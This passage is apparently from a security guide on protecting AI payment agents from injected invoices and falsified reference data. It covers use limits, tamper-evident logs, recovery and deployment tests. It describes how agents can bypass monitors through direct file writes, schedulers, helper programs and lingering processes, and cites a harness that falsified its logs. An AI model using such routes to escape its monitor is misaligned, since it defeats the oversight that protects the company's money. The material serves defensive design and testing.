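Each permission also has a use limit, which is one by default but can be changed by the application. As with Agenra's approvals, a failed call still counts as a use. A payment system may report an error after sending the money, so this rule prevents an automatic retry from paying twice. The user's permissions and the application's own list have separate counts, and both must allow the call.

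Shivakumar and colleagues tested an early version of Agenra with live agents. An agent running on the model Qwen sent the raw private report in 15 of 20 attacked runs with no guard, and in none with Agenra. A simpler guard that the researchers had written by hand worked equally well, and the agent completed only 5 of the 20 tasks in every setup. These trials therefore give no reason to prefer Agenra to a careful hand-written check, though Agenra adds a way to examine changes to the rules.

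### Changing the rules without breaking the work

Use limits can make a harmless-looking change go wrong. Suppose a company's rules contain two permissions, and the monitor always uses the first one that fits:

1. One payment to vendor B
2. One payment to vendor A

Someone then widens the first permission to "one payment to vendor A or vendor B", expecting the agent to still be able to do everything it could before.

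| Payments the agent proposes | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Both go through | A uses the first permission, so the monitor blocks B |
| A, then A again | The monitor blocks the second | Both go through |

The broader rule has blocked a legitimate payment and allowed a duplicate. A quick test might miss both errors, because paying B and then A still works.

Agenra's checker compares the old and new rules and issues a certificate if it can show that every sequence of calls the old rules allowed is still allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions to test it, including changes of order, removals and new limits. The checker certified all 21 revisions that preserved existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. Each check took about a tenth of a second. Because the researchers wrote the revisions themselves, the perfect score may not carry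 over to the changes that companies make. The checker also certified one change from a real product, the app builder Dyad, which had raised its limit on free messages from five to ten.

A certificate doesn't mean that the new rules are safe. When the researchers doubled the number of times the agent could send the report, the checker certified the change because every old workflow still worked. The agent could then send the report twice if it obtained a second approval. In the payment example, a change from one payment of $48,200 to two would be certified for the same reason. The checker also certified doubling the number of lookups, but that change only let the agent confirm the address again.

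A company therefore needs a second test that looks for forbidden results. Agenra includes a search that tries every sequence of calls up to a chosen length, using a supplied list of possible tool results. It found the second send, but a search of up to eight events took 159 seconds and visited more than 12 million states. Because the time rises steeply with length, the method suits only small workflows.

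### When the designated record is false

Trident and Agenra both take the account number from a designated record, so an email can't supply it. Both depend on that record being correct. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised directory can return a wrong address, which the monitor will accept because it followed its lookup rule. *Trident* lets the administrator declare a source trusted if no attacker can write to it, and assumes that the administrator is right. A vendor record doesn't meet that condition if an attacker can change it through a supplier portal or by deceiving a clerk.

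The published tests of Trident don't include a falsified vendor record, but its design suggests that it would allow the resulting payment. Suppose a thief persuades a clerk to replace the caterer's account in the vendor record with the thief's own. When the caterer later sends a genuine invoice with no injected text, the monitor copies the thief's account into the slot and labels it trusted. The payment fits the template, the ceiling and the root policy, so it goes through without human approval.

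A person might not review a payment outside the task's rules either. Trident skips the user's review when the root policy permits a call and all of the call's inputs are trusted. The amount on an invoice is untrusted, so the user would still review an extra payment based on that invoice. But if the user had stated the amount in the original request, the monitor could approve the payment without the user's review, because it would also treat the thief's account as trusted.

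The $5,000 cap limits the loss from one payment, but the next invoice starts a new task with a new use of the template.

A template can even remove a useful comparison. In the original $48,200 test, if a thief has changed the record but the agent takes the account number from a genuine invoice, the numbers don't match and the monitor blocks the payment. A template takes the account number from the record, so the monitor no longer compares the record with the correct number on the invoice.

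The result depends on which record fills the slot. In the table, as in the previous section, 4417 is the vendor's confirmed account, 9082 is the thief's, and 6630 may be the vendor's new one.

| What has happened | Account on the invoice | Vendor master file | Verified copy | Paid if the master file fills the slot | Paid if the verified copy fills it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 4417 | 4417 | 4417 | 4417 | 4417 |
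| A thief has forged the invoice | 9082 | 4417 | 4417 | 4417 | 4417 |
| A thief has changed the master file | 4417 | 9082 | 4417 | 9082 | 4417 |
| The vendor has moved, but nobody has confirmed it | 6630 | 6630 | 4417 | 6630 | 4417 |

Filling the slot from the verified copy keeps the money from the thief in every row, but in the last row it sends an honest vendor's payment to an old account. The company can prevent this by keeping the earlier comparison between the invoice and the verified copy, which would hold the payment if the two differ. The invoice could then only make the monitor stricter, like an untrusted hint about a tool. Someone who sends forged invoices could still delay genuine ones and use up the time of the employees who check them.

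## Finding a corrupted record and undoing its effects

Some false values will get past every check described so far, so a company also needs a way to find them afterwards. The monitor's own log is a poor place to look. If a thief changes a vendor's account in the vendor master file from 4417 to 9082, and the monitor reads that file, the log shows a permitted payment to 9082, just as it would if the vendor had really moved its account. More generally, Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that if two possible histories leave identical records and a claim is true in only one of them, no rule that reads only those records can settle the claim. The company therefore needs a second source that the person who changed the record doesn't control.

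### What each second source can see

| Method | Second source | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the live record with the verified copy | The earlier confirmation of the account | A value that was already false when it entered the copy |
| Reconcile payments with bank records | The company's own bank | A false account that is still on the vendor record |
| Ask the vendor whether the money arrived | The vendor | A thief who controls the contact the company uses |
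| Read notices from banks | The receiving bank | An account that looks normal to its bank |
| Alert on a change followed by a large payment | The record's change history | A thief who waits or takes small amounts |
| Keep tamper-evident logs | The log's latest code, stored elsewhere | An entry that was false when somebody wrote it |

A program can compare the vendor master file with the verified copy and list every vendor whose account or contact details differ. This catches a change however it was made, but only if the false value is in the file when the program runs. The Washington State Auditor's Office, in *Are your ACH internal controls strong enough to protect you from fraudsters?* (2022), warns that dishonest employees sometimes switch an account back and forth in case someone is watching. If the monitor already pays from the verified copy, somebody should also check that copy against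 the contract, call record and name check behind each entry.

Bank records show where the money went, so they can reveal an account number that someone changed and then changed back. *Beware of employee fraud in the digital payment age* (2021), from the same office, recommends comparing the account numbers in the bank's payment records with those in the vendor master file. If the thief's account is still on file, the two will match and the comparison will miss the fraud, so the company should also compare the bank's records with the verified copy. It should also look for vendors that share an account with each other or with an employee.

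This reconciliation should run in both directions. A payment that appears at the bank but not in the monitor's log may have bypassed the monitor, and a payment that appears only in the log may have failed. Bank statements often combine a day's transfers into one line, so the company has to keep the file that lists them separately. The person reconciling the records should not be able to edit vendor records or release payments, because an employee in Kendra Walker's position could then be responsible for checking for her own thefts.

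The vendor knows whether it has been paid. *AP Fraud Bootcamp* (Richardson, 2026), a set of training slides for accounts-payable staff, lists a call to confirm receipt as a separate step from the call that confirms new bank details. An employee might ask, "Did you receive $48,200 for invoice 1187?" This can expose a false invoice as well as a diverted payment, because a vendor that never sent invoice 1187 will say so.

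Banks send two kinds of notice that can help staff find a corrupted record. One warns of suspicious activity, and in Baltimore it came 22 days after the account switch. The other, a notification of change, tells the payer that the account details in a payment need correcting. *Renewed Focus*, a bulletin from Washington State's Office of Financial Management (OFM), quotes the rule that the payer must make the correction within six banking days or before its next payment to that account, whichever is later. Because a notification of change also leads the payer to change its records, staff should accept one only through the company's own bank.

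An alert on recent changes can be a simple test:

alert if days since the last change ≤ W and amount ≥ A

With W = 30 days and A = $50,000, both of Baltimore's 2025 payments would have triggered the rule, since they came 2 and 19 days after the account change. A thief who knew the rule could avoid it by waiting 31 days. Flagging the first three payments after any change, however long the wait, would prevent this. The rule should also cover changes to contact details, since those may come months before the account change.

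### A hash chain with three entries

The alert depends on an accurate change history, which an insider might edit. A hash chain makes such edits visible. Each entry gets a hash, a code like those used to pin tool descriptions, computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, also includes the entry's number in the calculation and uses a standard function called SHA-256.

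The example below replaces SHA-256 with simple arithmetic. Each entry's code is calculated by multiplying the previous code by 3, adding the number in the entry, and keeping the last three digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clerk records confirmed account 4417 | 3 × 0 + 4417 = 4417 | 417 |
| 2. Import job changes the account to 9082 | 3 × 417 + 9082 = 10333 | 333 |
| 3. Monitor allows a payment of $48,200 | 3 × 333 + 48200 = 49199 | 199 |

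The company sends the number of entries, 3, and the latest code, 199, to an outside auditor. Suppose an insider then tries to hide the change of account:

1. The insider changes 9082 to 4417 in entry 2. The code for that entry should now be 668, but the log still has 333.
2. The insider replaces 333 with 668. The code for entry 3 should now be 204, but the log still has 199.
3. The insider replaces 199 with 204. The log is now consistent, but its last code doesn't match the auditor's.

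The insider could instead delete entry 3. The first two entries would still form a valid chain, so only the auditor's count and code would reveal the deletion. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes. To detect such deletions, the system's verifier accepts a code and an entry count kept outside the log.

The toy arithmetic is easy to defeat, since changing 9082 to 8082 also gives 333. With SHA-256, finding a second entry with the same code is infeasible in practice.

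An append-only log accepts new entries but blocks edits and deletions, so staff correct a mistake by adding another entry. Whoever runs the log's storage may still be able to turn off that restriction. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log still requires trust in its operator if the operator is also the party being examined. Certificate Transparency, a log of the certificates that identify websites, addresses this problem by letting the public audit the log.

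Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in a customer's cloud account, is a working example. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, the service produces a signed file every hour containing a hash of each new log file and the signature of the previous hourly file. A customer who turns this on still has to run the check, which AWS says works backwards from the newest file and reports any period it can't validate. The signed files are stored in the same place as the logs, so the customer should give them stricter permissions or copy them elsewhere.

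### True history, false entries

A valid chain shows that nobody has rewritten the log since the outside party received its latest code. It doesn't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it, or that every event has an entry. If a clerk logs a phone call that never took place, the chain will still be valid.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and records what it does. They made the harness write false records in 28 runs. In half of them it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in every run.

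A second log, kept outside the harness, recorded the traffic between the harness and the model. Checking each log against the other exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a later test on 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, the method found 64 of 66 altered records and did not wrongly flag any of the 84 clean records as altered.

Careful reading was an unreliable way to find altered records. One AI reviewer identified 49% of them and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean records. Another identified 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the clean records. A human panel identified 37% of the altered records.

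However, a second log of payments would not expose the thief's account, because both logs would correctly show that the money went to 9082. Dai and colleagues met the same problem when they had a harness give the model a false test result. The log of model traffic contained the false result, and only a separate record of how the test program had ended revealed that it was false. For a payment, the vendor or its bank has to provide the equivalent evidence. After the discovery, the tamper-evident log can still show when the account changed and which login changed it.

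### What brings fraud to light

ACFE's 2026 study of occupational fraud gives some idea of how companies find thefts by insiders. Tips exposed 43% of cases, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Automated monitoring of transactions or data found only a few per cent. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so vendors' tips exposed roughly one case in 20.

The time before detection varied widely:

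| What exposed the fraud | Median duration |
|---|---|
| Notice from the police | 24 months |
| Tip | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring | 7 months |
| Surveillance | 6 months |

ACFE's report overstates what these figures show when it says that longer and costlier frauds "will occur" in organisations without proactive detection. Companies that pay for monitoring may also have better-trained staff and stricter approvals, which could shorten frauds even without monitoring. Different detection methods may also find different kinds of fraud. A program can quickly spot two vendors with the same account, while the police may come across a fraud only after it has grown large.

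The way ACFE sorts cases also favours monitoring. Suppose a company's software catches one fraud at six months and misses another, which a colleague reports at 18 months. ACFE counts the first under monitoring and the second under tips, so the fraud the software missed lengthens the detection time for tips instead of monitoring. The samples are also small. ACFE's table of losses by detection method has 50 cases for automated monitoring and 32 for police notice.

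The low share for automated monitoring is equally hard to interpret. In ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), 82% of organisations said they used some form of data analysis against fraud. A lack of software is therefore probably not the main reason for the low share, although the two studies surveyed different groups. Software that looks for unusual payments may not flag a payment to the account on file. It may also stop some frauds so early that nobody reports them as cases.

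The figures support giving vendors an easy way to report a missing payment to someone outside accounts payable. That person should check the bank's records and the verified copy, because the payment system may show the stolen money as paid.

### How much a delay can cost

The interval between comparisons limits how long a false account can stay unnoticed. Let T be the number of days between comparisons, λ the average number of payments to the vendor per day, and m the average payment. If a thief changes the account just after a comparison, the money exposed before the next one is about:

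exposure = λ × m × T

Suppose the vendor sends one $48,200 invoice a week, so λ = 1/7. The last column includes an assumed two more days for staff to investigate and stop payments.

| Comparison | Exposure before the next comparison | Exposure with a two-day response |
|---|---|---|
| Every 7 days | $48,200 | About $62,000 |
| Every 30 days | About $206,600 | About $220,300 |

If the change happens at a random moment, the average exposure before the next comparison is half the worst case. Daily comparisons would reduce the worst case to about $6,900 on average, but the company pays each invoice in full, so it would lose either nothing or $48,200.

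The formula assumes that the thief only diverts genuine invoices at their usual rate. A thief who can add false invoices could use the monitor's whole daily allowance of $200,000, or $1.4 million in a week. A thief who knows the payment schedule can time the change to divert the largest invoice. If the thief restores the old account before each comparison, a shorter T may not help. Checking every payment against the verified copy before it is sent avoids these problems, as long as the copy is correct.

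### Recovering from a false record

Once a comparison or a phone call reveals a false account, the company should take these steps in order:

1. Freeze the record, so that nobody can change it and no payment can use it.
2. Restore the last verified value.
3. List every decision the monitor has made since the change.
4. Recheck the other records that the same writer has touched.
5. Recall the payments that went to the wrong account.
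6. Treat everything the agent derived from the false value as untrusted.

A second employee should call the bank as soon as the company identifies a stolen payment, without waiting for steps 2 to 4.

The freeze should take effect at the gateway, because a change to the record could take seven minutes to reach the monitor. The company should also suspend the login that added the thief's account to the record. Otherwise a nightly import could put the account back.

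The company should restore the correct account from the verified copy rather than the latest backup, which may also contain the false account. If the monitor rejects old versions, the company has to issue the correct account under a new version number. An employee should confirm the account with the vendor again before lifting the freeze, using contact details that predate the attack.

For step 3, the log needs to show which version of the record each decision used. Times alone can mislead because of the same delay. In this example, version 17 has the correct account and version 18 has the thief's:

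| Decision | Version used | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, four minutes after the change: allowed $9,600 to 4417 | 17 | Nothing |
| Wednesday: allowed $48,200 to 9082 | 18 | Recall the payment |
| Thursday: blocked $12,500 to 4417 | 18 | Pay the vendor after confirming the account |
| Friday: stored an approval for $61,000 to 9082 | 18 | Cancel the approval |

Few agent systems can yet find a corrupted record and undo its effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' stored memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to undo changes. None reported how well recovery worked after corruption or what resources it required. The survey recommends linking every action to the records that justified it.

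Step 4 may involve far more than one vendor's records. If the false value came through the shared service account, the company has to check everything that either the agent or the import job wrote. It can start by searching for the thief's account number, phone number and email address in other vendor records.

#### Getting the money back

In its *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* guidance, the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, tells victims to ask the sending bank for a recall or reversal as soon as they recognise the fraud. It also tells them to request a letter in which their bank agrees to cover the receiving bank's losses if the return proves mistaken, and to file a complaint with the centre. In 2025 the centre's team froze 61% of the money at stake in domestic incidents, close to the 58% for all the cases it took up. These figures measure money frozen, not money returned,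 and cover only cases that victims reported and that met the team's criteria.

A receiving bank doesn't have to return an ACH payment, and the thief may already have moved the money. Since April 2025, Nacha's rules have required the bank to report the status of a return request within ten banking days. In the ACFE study, 56% of organisations defrauded by insiders recovered nothing, 29% recovered part of their loss and 15% recovered all of it, according to CFO Brew's *employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*.

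#### Removing what the agent learned from the false value

Correcting the vendor record doesn't correct the agent's notes. The agent may have saved a payment template with account 9082, or a summary stating that the vendor changed banks in March. A program that looks for unusual payees may also have learned from two stolen payments that 9082 is normal for this vendor.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a simulated supply-chain assistant. When they corrected a false fact but left an outdated conclusion based on it in the assistant's memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of the test questions correctly. It answered 99.6% correctly when they also removed the conclusion.

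Existing memory software often keeps conclusions drawn from a corrupted record. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems and found that 70% to 94% of the affected items remained available after a deletion, correction or change of tools. The paper's method first withdraws everything derived from the bad value, then rebuilds what it can from sound sources and returns an item to use only if it passes a check. This reduced the share still available to zero, but only because the system had a complete record of which items were derived from which. After corrections, it restored 45% of the potentially repairable items in one set of tasks and 33% in the other, so the agent lost much useful memory.

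Withdrawing everything may remove conclusions that are still true. For example, a note that a vendor is active might rest on both a recent payment and a signed contract, so it stays true even if the payment turns out to be false. Chae and colleagues had a language model record only the facts that supported each conclusion. The model captured about half of the links in the longest chains of reasoning, but following those links still reached 95% to 100% of the conclusions that needed repair, compared with about two-thirds for an equally large random selection.

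Those tests involved yes-or-no facts and ordinary errors, with no attacker trying to hide a link. For payments, the cautious approach is to withdraw every affected note, template and summary and rebuild them from the verified record. The company should keep the withdrawn items where investigators can read them but the agent and the monitor can't, because deleting them would destroy evidence of how the false account spread.

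## Testing the reference data and judging whether it is safe enough

Before the company lets its agent pay real invoices, somebody has to approve the deployment. That person probably didn't build the system and can't rely on a diagram of it, because the diagram may show that the agent has a read-only login when the login still has write access that an engineer granted during a trial.

Six tests can provide better evidence. They should run in the order below, because protecting the records achieves little if the agent can pay without going through the monitor.

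| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | Triggers every kind of action that can move money, change a record or start a program | Each action has a matching decision in the monitor's log, or another control blocked it |
| 2. Direct changes | Uses the agent's login and tools to try to create, edit, replace, rename and delete each record in the inventory | No protected record changes, and false values in the records that the agent fills in can't release a payment |
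| 3. Business route | Sends forged changes of bank details by email, supplier portal and phone | None reaches the verified copy |
| 4. Old rules | Offers the monitor version 11 of the rules, with its valid signature, after version 12 | The monitor keeps version 12 and raises an alert |
| 5. Missing source | Disconnects each source in turn, both at start-up and during work | Payments stop, or continue only on saved data that hasn't expired |
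| 6. Planted record | Puts a false account on file and times its discovery | Staff freeze it before the possible loss passes a limit set in advance |

Tests 1, 2, 4 and 5 belong in a separate test system with invented vendors, a simulated bank and no internet connection. Agents had internet access in the UK hacking exercise described earlier. The institute contained that incident within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*.

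In test 2, the tester should ask the agent to make the changes and also try to make them directly by typing commands under the agent's login. If the agent refuses, the record stays the same, but the login may still have permission to change it. Another model, or the same model after a convincing prompt injection, might then make the change.

Tests 3 and 6 need the company's real staff, who shouldn't know which requests are forged. The tester can protect the company's money by inventing a vendor and using two bank accounts the company owns. If a forged request succeeds, the payment goes from one company account to another. Some forgeries should copy the Baltimore method, changing the contact first and the bank account weeks later.

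For test 6, the company must decide how much it can bear to lose. If the limit is $100,000 and a vendor bills $48,200 a week, staff have about 14 days to find and freeze a false account. If they compare records once a month, the tester should plant the account the day after a comparison, when it is likely to last longest.

### Which actions reach the monitor

Test 1 is harder than it looks because an agent can act without making a tool call that the monitor sees, such as by starting a program that opens its own network connection. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure how many actions a control checks. They identified 15 paths from an agent's decision to its effect and eight control designs, ranging from no control to one in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

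guardscope first examines a control's source code and predicts which paths it can check. It then runs a fixed set of 15 actions and compares the control's log with a separate sensor in the kernel. An action counts as checked if the control evaluated it, prevented if something outside the control's policy blocked it, and bypassed if it took effect without either.

The researchers ran every design with Pi, a program for running agents, and repeated one gateway design with another such program, OpenClaw, which produced the same counts. The gateway tests used Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and the kernel test used the ActPlane control. Guardscope replayed the same actions each time, so the tests didn't use a language model.

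| Where the control was | Actions checked | Actions that bypassed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over the web protocol HTTP | Only the HTTP tool calls | All the others |
| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | Only the HTTP tool calls | All the others except two blocked connections |
| Gateway that also covers local tools, with the same block | All 7 tool calls | 6 |
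| Inside the agent's software, with or without a gateway | All 7 tool calls | 8 |
| Operating-system kernel | 7 other actions | All 7 tool calls and one network message |

The eight actions that bypassed the controls inside the agent's software included writing files, starting programs, connecting directly to the network and reading credentials. An agent could use such actions to edit a monitor's rules or find a password, so a perfect score on tool calls is weak evidence that the reference data is safe.

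ActPlane checked almost exactly the actions that the other controls missed. Adding up the separate results suggests that ActPlane and a control inside the agent's software would together have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though the researchers did not test that combination. A kernel control also records less detail. It can record that a program opened a file or connected to an address, but not which tool call caused this or what the message contained.

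By the researchers' analysis, five paths bypass every design outside the kernel:

- A tool's own code reads or writes a file directly.
- The agent sends a request through a helper program on the same machine.
- The agent gives a job to a scheduler, which runs it later.
- A program keeps working after the tool call that started it has ended.
- A tool's server sends a request back into the agent's software.

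The test runs included only the first of these. The 15 actions covered four of the 15 paths, so the findings for the other 11 come from studying the designs. The study also measured only coverage, so a control that checks a payment and wrongly approves it still counts as having checked it.

A company can take the same precaution as guardscope, which sends an action that the rules must deny before it counts anything, and continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. This check is useful because a monitor that has started may not yet be enforcing its rules. ActPlane, for instance, failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions that the researchers tried.

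For the invoice agent, the independent record can be the simulated bank's list of instructions. Every instruction the bank received should match an approval in the monitor's log. The tester should also have a simple program try to contact the bank directly using the agent's login. The bank should refuse the attempt.

### What 300 clean attempts can show

Suppose the tester makes 300 attempts to change a record and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

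(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 attempts would all fail less than 5% of the time. The bound is about 10% after 30 failed attempts with no successes, and about 0.1% after 3,000.

The attempts are often not fully independent. If a tester writes ten forged letters and sends each one 30 times, the company learns a lot about those ten letters but little about new ones. For new letters, n is closer to 10, so the exact formula gives a bound of about 26%.

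A thief doesn't choose attacks at random either. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to attempt a change and exactly one works. A tester who picks 300 at random, with repeats allowed, has a 74% chance of missing it. The success rate across all 1,000 is 0.1%, well within the bound, but a thief who finds the working method can use it every time. If the tester's list omits the nightly import, more attempts on the other routes won't reveal the weakness.

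The bound is therefore most useful for tests of people and language models, which may respond differently to similar requests. For a protected record, even one successful change in 300 attempts should count as a failure, because the thief can repeat it.

### Checking permissions from the configuration

A company can rule out many attacks at once by checking permissions. If only three logins can change the vendor master file, and the agent can't use any of them, every attempt at a direct edit should fail, including the ones nobody thought to test.

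*Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019) describes a "before the fact audit", in which an administrator reviews what a user could do before the user requests anything. For each protected record, the company can export a list of the logins with write permission, including those that get it through a group. It can then apply the minimum rule from the tracing section to that list.

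The export should come from the live system, since the test system may have different settings. Even then, the company can't tell from the configuration whether a bug makes the software ignore its permissions, or whether a clerk will change a record after reading a convincing email. Test 2 can catch the bug and test 3 can catch the clerk's mistake, so the company needs all three kinds of evidence.

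### Turning a proof's assumptions into tests

Some suppliers offer a machine-checked proof that their monitor works. Such a proof shows that if certain assumptions hold, a certain property follows. A proof checker such as Lean confirms every step of the reasoning, but not that the assumptions are true of a particular company's computers or that the property is the one the company needs.

Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove several properties of the policy engine in Tether, the monitor that tracks labels on files. For instance, the order in which an administrator combines policies doesn't affect the verdict, and a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. An administrator can also prove a company-specific rule, such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file".

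These proofs start from a list of the actions that a command performed. A separate part of Tether produces that list by observing the command, and the proofs assume that it is right. Each such assumption can become a test:

| Tether's assumption | What the company can test |
|---|---|
| An attacker can't alter the monitor or its rules | Try to change the program, the rules and the labels under the agent's login |
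| Tether correctly works out what each command did | Run commands with known effects and compare them with Tether's list |
| The files' starting labels are right | List every file with the default label and look for sensitive ones |
| The operating system, network proxy and other supporting software work correctly | Check their versions and settings, and apply security updates |
| Databases and background services are outside its detailed tracking | Confirm that Tether blocks access to them or that another control covers them |

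Sistla and colleagues tested the second assumption by fuzzing, which means running large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The company still has to test the other assumptions on its own system. Trident's proof also assumes that no outsider can change a trusted source. Test 3 can check this assumption for the vendor record.

### What official guidance requires and advises

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security measures, SP 800-53. One entry, AC-25, calls for a reference monitor that meets Anderson's three requirements from 1972. But CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows that the entry is not in any of the catalogue's baselines, the standard sets of measures that US federal agencies start from, so an agency has to decide to add it.

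Other entries in NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, cover restricting who may change a system, requiring approval by two people, signing components and detecting unauthorised changes to settings. A company would use these measures to protect a monitor's rules.

SP 800-205, by Hu and colleagues, deals more directly with reference data. It covers "attributes", which are facts about a user, a file or the circumstances that an access decision depends on. Hu and colleagues state that whoever requests access must not be able to influence the decision by altering the attributes of the thing requested. They advise organisations to detect unintended changes, log every change, protect against replayed messages and refresh stored values so that they match the true ones. They also warn that a value can come from an authentic source and still be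 wrong. The guide is for federal agencies, but other organisations can use it voluntarily.

NIST has not finished an equivalent for AI agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists versions of the catalogue for single agents and groups of agents only as proposals. (An executive order in September 2026 required US agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) announces a draft that classifies attacks on agents and ways to reduce them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

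The closest current US advice is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA. One of its ten practices is to validate and secure monitors. All ten are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them.

The Australian government's guidance is more specific. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) announced the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* in June 2026. Government agencies are expected to apply this best-practice guidance, which distinguishes what they "must" do from what they "should" do. It doesn't bind private companies.

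| Measure | Status in the addendum |
|---|---|
| Confirm data quality, governance and security before going beyond early design or experiments | Must |
| Give each agent its own identity and prevent it from granting itself access | Must |
| Test that agents stay within their constraints and access controls | Must |
| Make a person accountable for the agent's decisions | Must |
| Monitor agents continuously | Must |
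| Watch for changes in constraints and authorisations | An example of what monitoring may include |
| Build in safeguards so that agents can't bypass approvals | Should |
| Protect the agent's memory from poisoning | Should |

A company that uses a payment agent should treat two of DTA's optional measures as compulsory, because they matter as much as the mandatory ones. The first is safeguards against bypassing approvals, which DTA only advises, although it requires a separate identity for each agent. The second is monitoring for changed authorisations, such as a raised payment limit. DTA requires continuous monitoring but lets each government agency decide whether it covers these changes.

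The testing requirement includes periodic review and re-validation, but DTA doesn't set a number of attempts or a maximum time for finding a false record. SP 800-205 likewise leaves organisations to design their own evaluation scheme. The person signing off therefore has to set the pass marks, preferably before seeing any results.

The company may not need an agent for the whole job. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, because an alternative may be less risky than an agent. In the payment example, an ordinary program could match each invoice to a purchase order, and the agent could handle only those that don't match.

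### Assessment of the invoice agent

Suppose the company has adopted the main protections from the earlier sections. The agent has a read-only login to the vendor master file and can't run commands. A gateway on another machine holds the bank credentials and pays only accounts in the verified copy. The rules are stored in a separate cloud account. They are signed and versioned, and they expire after 24 hours. The agent may pay up to $50,000 per invoice and $200,000 a day without a person's approval.

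The agent fills in three of the 15 records in the inventory as part of its work: the vendor's identity, the invoice currency and its own notes. The other 12 are protected. The results below are invented for illustration.

| Test | Result | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | Of 40 actions, 31 had a matching decision and the firewall blocked the other 9 | Pass |
| 2. Direct changes, protected records | None of 300 attempts on the 12 records succeeded, and the live configuration gives the agent no write permission on them | Pass |
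| 2. Direct changes, records the agent fills in | A forged invoice made the agent name the wrong vendor, and the monitor approved payment to that vendor's account | Fail |
| 3. Business route | None of 20 forged requests reached the verified copy | Pass, on limited evidence |
| 4. Old rules | The monitor rejected version 11 and raised an alert | Pass |
| 5. Missing source | Payments stopped correctly, except that the monitor kept using old exchange rates | Fail for foreign currencies |
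| 6. Planted record | An employee found the false account after nine days, when calling to confirm a payment | Pass for a vendor with one $48,200 invoice a week |

**The company should approve the agent for dollar invoices that match a purchase order, once a repeat of test 2 passes.** For these invoices, an ordinary program should take the vendor's identity and the currency from the order instead of from the agent, so the forged invoice could no longer determine who gets paid. An employee should handle all other invoices until the company has fixed the exchange-rate fault and found a safe way to identify vendors without an order.

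The approval also needs a cap on automatic payments of $100,000 per vendor in any 14 days. In nine days, the vendor in test 6 could lose two payments totaling $96,400, just under the $100,000 the company is willing to lose. A larger vendor could lose far more, because the monitor can approve up to $1.8 million in that time. Before approving payments above the cap, an approver should call the vendor to ask whether the earlier payments arrived, since checking the account on file would only confirm the thief's number.

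The main remaining risk is a false account in the verified copy. Twenty attempts without a success are consistent with a success rate of up to about 14%. At the ten forged requests a year assumed earlier, more than one could succeed each year, and each success could cost up to $100,000 if staff find the false account within 14 days. None of the six tests measures the risk that two dishonest employees approve a false account together.

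The finance director should be named as the person who accepts this risk, because DTA is right to want a person accountable for an agent's decisions and the director controls the staff who confirm bank details. The approval should expire after a year, or sooner if the company changes the agent's model, its tools, the gateway or the payment system, because controls can be lost during such changes, as happened in Baltimore.
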